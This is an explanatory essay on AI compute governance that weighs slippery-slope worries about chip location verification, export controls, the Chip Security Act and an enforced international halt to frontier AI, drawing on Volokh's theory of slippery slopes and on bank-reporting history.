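# Slippery slope worries about compute controls, chip tracking and surveillance in AI governance

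## What compute controls are, and what a slippery slope argument has to show

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence by regulating the chips it runs on. "Compute" can mean either the computing power that trains or runs AI systems or the chips that supply it. US law already restricts where companies may ship advanced AI chips, and EU law places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Some advocates of safer AI would go further and track every advanced chip, or enforce an international halt to the most capable systems.

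Critics answer that controls like these will not stay narrow. A government that begins by checking who buys chips may later monitor what people compute with them, and whoever runs the controls may gain power over the economy that nobody intended to give them. Logic textbooks usually list slippery slope arguments like this one among the fallacies, but judges and constitutional thinkers as far back as James Madison have relied on them.

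### Why regulators look to chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them and share them worldwide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them out of someone's hands (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). They are also hard to hide in large numbers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), and those chips fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. Officials can count them and rate their speed. Very few firms make them. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML supplies essential machines to the factories.

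The best reason to think chip rules could stay narrow is that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. A rule limited to those chips would not apply to phones or laptops.

Controlling chips is an imperfect way to govern AI, though. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given AI capability. Some powerful systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4.

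### From ownership to the off switch

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. A threshold only determines whom the rule covers, and regulators mostly rely on the compute figure that the developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the US or the UK.

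The other controls form a ladder, from knowing who has a chip up to deciding whether it works.

Some compute controls concern who has access to chips. Know-your-customer rules require cloud providers to verify who their customers are and sometimes to report them. A company that wants to rent ten thousand chips for a month would have to prove its identity, name its real owners and state its purpose. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, imposed such identity checks for foreign customers. Export controls cover sales, so a firm needs a government licence to ship a listed AI chip to a buyer in China. But the US Commerce Department has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after it is exported, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

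**Location verification** checks that a chip is in the country or region where it should be, in order to counter smuggling. A server sends the chip a short signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A quick enough reply to a server in Singapore, for example, rules out a chip in Shanghai. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a Georgetown University report of September 2026, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act lists them among its options. Congress is negotiating the act as part of the annual defense bill, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

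**What it computes.** A chip's workload is the computation it is carrying out. Metering counts the operations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the firmware. A workload check identifies what kind of job is running. Ansari reports that classifiers that use power draw, network traffic and similar signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their jobs.

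Offline licensing controls whether a chip runs. The chip needs a valid digital licence to operate, and it uses up the licence as it works. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on, verify or limit how the chip is used. The more advanced ones are mostly still proposals. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that this would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

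### Two different things to fear

Critics of compute controls tend to treat two worries as one. The first is surveillance of ordinary users, in which officials, or companies acting for them, learn what private people and businesses do with computers. The second is concentration of power in whoever runs the controls. Heim and colleagues, who favor compute governance, concede both. They write that giving more people access to compute records raises the chance of leaks and intrusion, and that central control over such a valuable resource invites corruption and regulatory capture.

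The worries come apart once one asks what each control reveals and what it lets the authority do.

| Question the control answers | Control | What the authority sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the chip? | Know-your-customer rule, export controls | Names of buyers and renters | Refuse a sale or rental |
| Where is it? | Location verification | A country or region | Detect smuggling |
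| What does it compute? | Metering, workload checks | Amount or type of computation | Catch a breach of the rules |
| Does it run? | Offline licensing | Possibly no more than the amount of use | Stop the chip |

Offline licensing could work without revealing anyone's code, but it would still give its operator the power to shut down part of the economy. An intrusive workload check would expose users' work without giving its operator that power. The design of the hardware also matters a lot. CNAS contrasts two kinds of security hardware: the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones, which protects the owner's data, and the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, whose built-in back door let officials read private data.

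So the remedies differ too. To limit surveillance, Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and apply customer checks only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute, which they think would barely burden consumers. Those measures don't address an off switch, for which they suggest courts and inspectors general and, more speculatively, cryptographic schemes that require several parties to agree before a large training run can start.

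### The form of the argument

Volokh's definition in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) fits this debate best. He defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A slippery slope argument therefore needs an acceptable first step, a worse outcome, and a mechanism by which the step makes the outcome more likely.

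Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, defines a slippery slope more narrowly than Volokh does. On his account, the steps must pass through a gray area where nobody can say exactly where to stop, and the person taking them must lose control there. This fits compute thresholds, since no natural boundary separates 10^24 FLOP from 10^25. But it fits the rest of the ladder of controls poorly, because the difference between locating a chip and reading its workload is clear. Someone can understand that difference and still fear that one will lead to the other, and Volokh's wider definition covers that fear.

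A slippery slope argument is a fallacy when it gives no mechanism linking the first step to the feared outcome, or when it treats a possibility as a certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of arguing that skipping college leads to having no degree, then no good job, then no enjoyment of life. Only the first link holds. "Track chips today and the state will read your email tomorrow" has the same defect until someone explains how one would lead to the other.

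Volokh thinks that whether a line exists between step A and step B matters less than whether "other citizens, judges, and legislators will draw the line there." He therefore thinks a common reply to slippery slope arguments, that a sensible society can take A and decline B, addresses the wrong question. The people who vote on B later may not be the people who accepted A on the understanding that it would go no further.

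His account also explains when the reply succeeds. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it, and everyone prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme. The moderates can vote with those who want face recognition to install cameras, then with those who want no cameras to block face recognition, so policy stays at the middle option. A slippery slope occurs only if something disrupts this arrangement.

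### Four routes from A to B

*A makes B cheaper.* In another version of the camera example, 20% of voters oppose cameras outright, 20% want them without face recognition or archives, and 60% want the full system, but three in ten in each of the last two groups would vote no because of the price. In an initial vote, the full system gets 42% and fails, while the modest version gets 56% and passes. A few years later, the cameras are installed and the price objection is gone, so the full system gets 60% even though nobody's principles have changed.

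With chips, the expensive part is tamper-proof hardware. Once manufacturers have built chips whose location reports regulators can trust, they already have much of what a trustworthy meter would need. O'Gara and colleagues note that some hardware-enabled mechanisms may require only new firmware. Of the four routes, this one seems the most plausible for chip tracking, and it has the most practical remedy. Volokh suggests that a government could deliberately buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. The equivalent would be a chip that can answer a location signal but is physically unable to report anything else.

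*A changes what people accept.* People who lack the time to study a question often take the existing law as evidence of what is right. Volokh's example is the pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials. When Congress later debated tracking internet use, both sides argued about whether it resembled pen registers, and few asked whether pen registers had been a good idea. A slope seems more likely when the two cases are similar. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) ran three experiments for *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* and attributed the slope to shifting category boundaries. The more alike the two ends of the slope are, the more willing people are to put them in the same category.

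For chips, the danger depends on which justification voters remember. They might remember a reporting rule for giant training runs as meaning that the state may inspect a few dangerous projects, or that the state may know what computers are doing. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where few people have firm views, and AI hardware is one of them.

*A creates interests that push for B.* A new agency has staff and a budget, which give it a reason to want a larger remit. A chip-verification office would have this incentive, and so would the firms that sold it equipment. Chip designers might join them. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a company such as Nvidia could profit from monitoring, because it would help stop customers from using cheap gaming chips for AI training. But a first step can also rouse opponents. Volokh notes that gun registration might energize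 gun-rights groups and make broader controls less likely. Chip companies that stand to lose customers also have considerable lobbying power.

*A fails unless B follows.* Volokh calls this the enforcement need slope. In his model, changing the law requires 55% of the vote. A harshly enforced marijuana ban gets 50% and fails, while a lightly enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Once the light ban is law, harsh enforcement also gets 60%, because a fifth of voters would have preferred no ban but would rather see a ban harshly enforced than flouted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a blog version of the argument, gives William Howard Taft as a real example. He opposed Prohibition, arguing that it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, but after it passed he upheld warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

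CNAS, which wants better chip controls, makes the critics' case when it says that export controls must steadily grow in scope to meet their goals, since better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware that a dangerous capability requires. The latest American rule did expand the controls. Foreign companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy, so in November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its licensing to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The department's export bureau, BIS (2026), presented the change as a way to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions. Enforcement drove this expansion, but the rule still targets corporate customers and is a long way from surveillance of ordinary users.

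The pressure this route creates depends on the goal of the controls. A government that only wants to oversee the most capable models can raise its threshold as the technology advances, because frontier models will stay expensive to train for as long as larger training runs keep producing worthwhile gains. But a government that wants to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands has to extend its controls to ever smaller machines. An enforced halt, such as the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, faces this second problem.

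### How much the risk has to rise

Even when the mechanism is plausible, people have to estimate how likely the slide is, and history is only of limited help. Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh admits that it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

Small yearly differences add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 1% chance each year of adopting pervasive monitoring of computers, and that a chip-tracking law would raise this to 3%. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of B within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over ten years that gives about 10% without the law and about 26% with it. The law then has to be worth a 16-point increase in the chance of B, which is a heavy price if B is very bad. Had it raised the yearly chance only to 1.1%, the ten-year figure would be about 10.5%, and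 most people who saw real benefit in tracking chips would accept that. (Someone who thinks B may be necessary would not count it as a price at all, a possibility that Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis raises.)

The comparison also needs a realistic estimate of the risk of B without the law. CNAS warns that without export controls, keeping advanced AI from malicious users could require an intrusive surveillance regime. If the yearly chance of B without the law were 4%, the ten-year risk would be about 34%. The chip-tracking law, at 26%, would then be the safer choice even for someone who cared only about avoiding surveillance.

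## Chip tracking, cloud customer checks and export controls: do narrow rules stay narrow?

Nobody has real numbers for that comparison, but there is some evidence. Congress is close to passing a chip-tracking law, the Chip Security Act. Governments have also been writing rules about AI chips and training compute since 2022, long enough for some to expand and others to disappear.

### The case for tracking exported chips

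Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

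Supporters say a location check would reveal very little. By the Action Fund's figure, it would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and it would not show what the owner is computing. Chip operators already log each chip's power use and temperature. Those logs reveal more than a rough location does, because power patterns can show when a company is training a model.

They also see tracking as the alternative to broader restrictions, because if officials can't tell where chips go, the only way to stop smuggling through Malaysia is to restrict sales to Malaysia. The Commerce Department has now done roughly that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented chips, also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.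 Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### How the delay check works

Delay-based location verification, the timed-signal check, must also confirm that the right chip is answering. The "landmark" server sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Nvidia's recent chips can already prove their identity this way. Once the server has checked the signature, it multiplies half the round-trip time by the signal's speed to get the farthest the chip could be from the server.

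Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign the reply. A cautious verifier might assume a radio link, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and set the limit at 1,500 km.

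If the server is in Singapore, either figure is enough to show that a chip is outside China, because Hainan, the island at China's southern end, is nearly 2,000 km away. In Hanoi, a 10 ms reply would not show that a chip was outside China, because the border is less than 200 km away. The chip would have to answer a nearby server in little more than 1 ms. The system therefore needs landmark servers close to the big data centers. IAPS estimated that 100 to 500 new servers would be enough, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

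Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that a smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't speed it up. A delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip might be, which looks suspicious. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a decoy near the server, so the tracking scheme depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

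CSET gave location checks a lukewarm endorsement. Its researchers call the diversion of chips to China indisputable, though they don't know the volume. They concluded that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but non-trivial cost. They also found serious shortcomings, which they think the debate has neglected. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). CSET would supplement them with physical inspections.

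CSET's preferred design is sensible for catching smugglers, but it amounts to a central register, which weakens one of the supporters' assurances. The Action Fund says location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only of credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. CSET wants a single body to know where every chip is supposed to be and to check that it is there, because chips change hands and scattered responsibility makes noncompliance more likely. Companies could choose their own methods at first, but Commerce could later impose one. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

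### What the critics object to

Nvidia's slogan in 2025 was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Chinese authorities had been pressing the company about whether its chips were secure, and it feared losing foreign customers. The slogan fails as an objection to location checks, because a check that measures signal delay needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It does apply to any later mandate that would let someone turn chips off remotely.

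The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise in private. By his account, summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the infeasibility argument became hard to take very seriously on November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, specialist firms that rent out AI chips, to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia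 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, has better objections. American hospitals and government agencies use the same chips that exporters ship abroad, so a flaw in the tracking feature would expose them too. The group also points out that investigators learn little from a chip's location. A chip in a Singapore server might be used by Google, or by a Chinese shell company to train a model.

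That last point matters most for the slippery slope argument. Supporters defend the check by saying how little it reveals, but officials ultimately want to know who benefits from the chip. If they can't learn that from its location, they have a reason to ask for more. According to the Center, the Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025 already directed officials to assess further mechanisms that would verify a chip's workload or change how it functions, including by slowing it or shutting it down. The Senate version called for a study of ways to modify chips that someone had "illicitly acquired."

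### How the bill has changed

The bill has narrowed on those points. Rep. Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered the newer version as an amendment to the annual defense bill on June 28 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Its study clause no longer mentions workloads or disabling smuggled chips. Officials would instead study protections against tampering and "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" to prevent unauthorized use. Companies could comply through on-site audits or attestations instead of signals. The act would apply only to exported data center chips, and the deadline for the first requirement would be a year after enactment, up from 180 days in the original.

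The protection against kill switches is weaker than supporters claim. The Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause is a rule of construction under which nothing in the section may be read as *directing* the Secretary of Commerce to require them. It also covers geofencing, other mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, and location checks that need new hardware. The Secretary may still be free to require any of these without being directed to. The amendment also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export control law and allows the Secretary to require "enhanced" mechanisms after the study. A future Secretary who wanted an off switch would have at least an argument that the law allows one. Congress could close the gap by changing "direct" to "authorize."

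The data might not stay with companies, because the Secretary could keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current end user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. This register of data center hardware would be far less intrusive than reading people's files, but it is more than the Action Fund describes.

The act was not yet law in early December 2026. *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the House passed its defense bill on July 22. Lawmakers spent the autumn negotiating over three chip measures for the final package. One was the act's tracking requirement, another would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed,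 according to Faisal. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirement will probably become law, but negotiators had not released the final text, and its wording may differ from the June version.

Foster, a sponsor of the location check, told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI. This gives critics a strong example of a supporter of chip tracking who also wants to control whether the chips work at all. It is only one congressman's plan, but it shows that the broader control has some support, and the location check would provide some of the tools for it. Whether the check would also win more votes for licensing is unknown.

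### Four years of widening and reversal

The rules that governments have already tried give a more mixed picture.

| Date | Move | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China | New control |
| October 2023 | Commerce redraws the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them | Widening |
| October 2023 | Executive order makes developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP | New control |
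| January 2024 | Commerce proposes customer checks for cloud firms | Proposal, not final when the administration changed |
| August 2024 | EU's AI Act takes effect with a 10^25 FLOP threshold; the duties start a year later | New control |
| January 2025 | Outgoing administration extends chip licensing worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule | Widening |
| January 2025 | New administration revokes the 2023 order | Reversal |
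| May 2025 | Commerce says it will withdraw the Diffusion Rule | Reversal |
| 2025–2026 | Washington lets Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China under licence | Reversal |
| November 2026 | Commerce extends licensing to rented chips and adds five countries | Widening |

Export controls have widened three times in four years, each time to close a gap that companies or smugglers could use, which is what one would expect from the enforcement mechanism. The largest expansion, the Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but Commerce never enforced it. It was formally rescinded in the same November 2026 document that introduced the controls on rented chips.

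The duties on American developers fared worse. The 10^26 reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, and no agency widened it in that time.

The 2024 proposal for customer checks would also have made cloud firms report foreign customers that trained large models. It stalled, but something like it has come back through export law. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, as Faisal reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds* (2026). Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want these lists, because demand exceeds supply and it can pick which neoclouds grow. A critic who worries about concentrated power might worry about Nvidia as much as about the government.

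The customers in question are still large. The licence requirement starts when an overseas data center supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The export formula gives an Nvidia H100 chip roughly 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far more than the single chip a student might rent. However, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as those of online shops and social media firms, and a data center can't rely on that exemption without some idea of what its customer is running. Asking a corporate client about its line of business is much milder than putting a meter on the chip, but it still means asking how the client uses the computing power.

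Europe's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, but it covers more models each year because developers train more above that size as hardware gets cheaper. The European Commission can adjust the figure without new legislation and can also designate a model that falls below it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the proposals is law. They go far beyond the 2023 reporting duty, which had ended well over a year before they came together. Strong controls can evidently get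 onto the agenda without a weaker one in force, which makes it harder to blame the reporting duty for these proposals.

### Bank reports and the Clipper chip

Older programs have had more time to expand. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report large cash transactions, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Adjusted for inflation, that would now be more than $75,000. The Treasury could have raised the threshold by regulation but didn't for half a century, so the rule came to cover smaller and smaller sums in real terms without anyone voting to widen it. Banks filed about 20.8 million of these reports in fiscal 2023. Since the 1990s banks have also had to report suspicious activity, and the Patriot Act of 2001 required them to verify their customers' identities.

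When the Supreme Court upheld the cash-reporting rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), Justice Lewis Powell warned in a concurrence that extending them significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation then extended the rules without creating an obvious occasion for a court to object.

The Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for officials, was never widely adopted. The National Security Agency developed it in 1993, and a year later a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the back door. Only one commercial phone ever contained the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and political support for it disappeared. The Center treats Clipper as a warning against chip tracking. The Action Fund replies that a location check needs no new hardware and can't read anyone's data, which is true of the delay method. Clipper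 is perhaps more useful as evidence that a democracy can refuse an intrusive device when the intrusion is obvious and an industry stands to lose sales.

A location check run by exporters looks more like the bank reports, because it is dull, companies do the work, and most people will never notice it. An off switch would look more like Clipper, because Nvidia's foreign customers would notice it immediately. Location checks are therefore more likely to extend to more chips, countries and customers than to lead to rules for reading workloads or disabling chips, which would probably meet much stiffer resistance.

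The AI record is too short to show whether narrow rules stay narrow. It covers only one change of party in the White House, which led to nearly all the American reversals of 2025, so those reversals are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Concern for chip companies' foreign sales drove much of the loosening of export rules, so that loosening is little evidence of whether objections to surveillance would stop rules from expanding. No government has yet had a mandatory location check in force for even a year, so nobody has seen what officials ask for next. Bank reporting also looked narrow in 1976, four years after the Treasury set its $10,000 threshold. Few people ever handled that much cash, and suspicious-activity reports were still twenty years away.

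## An enforced halt to frontier AI: must the controls keep widening?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say their rule will stay narrow. But people who want governments to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, expect the controls on it to tighten over the years, and they think a halt would fail otherwise.

### The case for a halt

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that beats people at every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in his Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that nobody would survive a failed first attempt to control a superintelligence, so people could not learn from the failure as engineers usually can. If he is right, one careless developer anywhere endangers everyone, and a halt that a few countries ignore achieves very little.

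Yudkowsky therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big chip clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the compute anyone may use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even at some risk of nuclear war.

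Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong argued over whether this was a call for violence. Some compared the proposal to chemical weapons treaties, while others pointed out that the bombs would fall on a country that had never signed. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky concedes that he is invoking force, but he distinguishes it from individual violence because lawful force is meant to be predictable and avoidable. The distinction is fair, but a country that rejected the treaty would still have to obey it to avoid the force.

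Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would stop development for as long as safety research needs, potentially decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less compute than some near-frontier models required as of August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models.

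Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the banned range would be impractical for anyone with fewer chips. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the monitoring would not initially cover home computers.

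The route to this treaty begins with measures close to today's. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. Next they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would not negotiate the bans until the third stage, when they would also test ways of checking what chips are doing. The full agreement would follow in the fourth stage.

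A critic of chip tracking can fairly cite this plan as evidence that some people see tracking as a first step. But the plan openly lists the later steps as aims, so anyone can read them before accepting the first. Many of the politicians who support chip tracking also want to keep advanced chips out of China, and they are unlikely to support a treaty under which Chinese inspectors would approve American training runs.

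### Who could tighten the rules

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day. If waiting posed a security risk, its director-general could immediately lower the FLOP limits, reduce the permitted cluster size or restrict more research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

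That veto would make the controls harder to widen, because two rivals would have to agree to any lasting expansion. Either could also block a loosening. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote unless they joined the council.

The remaining safeguards mostly protect governments. Inspectors could not take data out of a training site, and no country would face more than 20 short-notice inspections a year at suspected sites. A state that used force would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had passed, and it could not annex territory. Whistleblowers would get asylum. Researchers could ask the technical body to change what counts as banned work, but the draft creates no court where they could appeal.

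Scher and colleagues would also have the technical body pass everything it collects, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, whose verification efforts would build on their intelligence agencies. Anyone worried about surveillance should want that clause changed first. The permitted monitoring tools also raise concerns about concentrated power, because they include switches that would let the council disable chips remotely.

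The agreement would have no end date. A country that withdrew would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### How fast a fixed cap stops working

A cap on training compute limits what AI can do only as long as methods don't improve. In a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

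A drop in the compute requirement from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is a factor of 100, or about 6.6 halvings (log₂(100)). At 8 months per halving, that would take about 53 months, or between 33 and 93 months across the interval. A developer could then match a model that the treaty bans today with a training run small enough to need no approval.

The table below continues the calculation, using MIRI's figure for H100 training speed. It leaves out memory limits, which would slow a single chip down.

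| Years into the halt | Compute for what first took 10^24 FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 32 years |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6 months |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 3 weeks |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 9 hours |

The largest permitted cluster would have to shrink on the same schedule, halving four times in 32 months, from 16 chips to one. The MIRI plan allows until the second year to register clusters of 16 and never requires single chips to be registered. Scher and colleagues say that clusters below 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find. Within about three years, the authority would have to either search for hardware it doesn't expect to find or slow the research.

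The cap could fall later or more slowly than this. MIRI set it below the level it considers dangerous, and if the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, for example, the cap could stay where it is for the first 53 months. Progress would probably also slow during a halt, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods. But progress can also come in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by an estimated factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress, so an authority lowering its cap on a fixed schedule would have fallen far behind.

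### From watching chips to watching researchers

Scher and colleagues write that if research continues, "any non-draconian verification regime would only be able to survive a few years," because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They propose limits on research partly to avoid policing everyone's hardware.

The limits could make a big difference. If they cut progress to, say, a quarter of its usual pace (an invented figure), then after ten years 16 H100s would still need almost two months for a run that would otherwise take about half an hour.

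Enforcing the halt would mean surveillance of people. The draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on new kinds of AI beyond machine learning and on faster AI chips. If the technical body banned any of this work outright, nobody could fund, publish or teach it. American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside high-risk organizations and monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted work. Medical AI and other narrow applications would stay legal.

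Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They point to a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, which suggests that governments can keep track of a small profession without terrorizing its members. Watching 5,000 people is also very different from mass surveillance. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach to AI, and those researchers need not be among the 5,000. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A security service that feared a breakthrough from outside this group of 5,000 would have a reason to watch more people.

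### Would a long halt need a police state?

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that the controls would probably have to keep widening. He doubted that a pause would end on time, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, and a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. In 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out.

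Barnett then asked what it would take to keep a pause going. Each country would have a huge economic incentive to defect, and governments can't stop one another from becoming tax havens. Training would also keep getting cheaper. He used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which then cost roughly $1 million. MIRI's cap is also 10^24 FLOP, so if he is right, it would eventually have to be lowered. Stopping better algorithms would require policing what people publish. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

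A commenter replied that countries would drop the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. The commenter is probably right about a democracy that faces the choice all at once, but that argument is less reassuring if the choice comes as a series of small extensions.

Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if it were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence showed that it was. So he disagrees with MIRI at least as much about the danger of AI as about the danger of surveillance.

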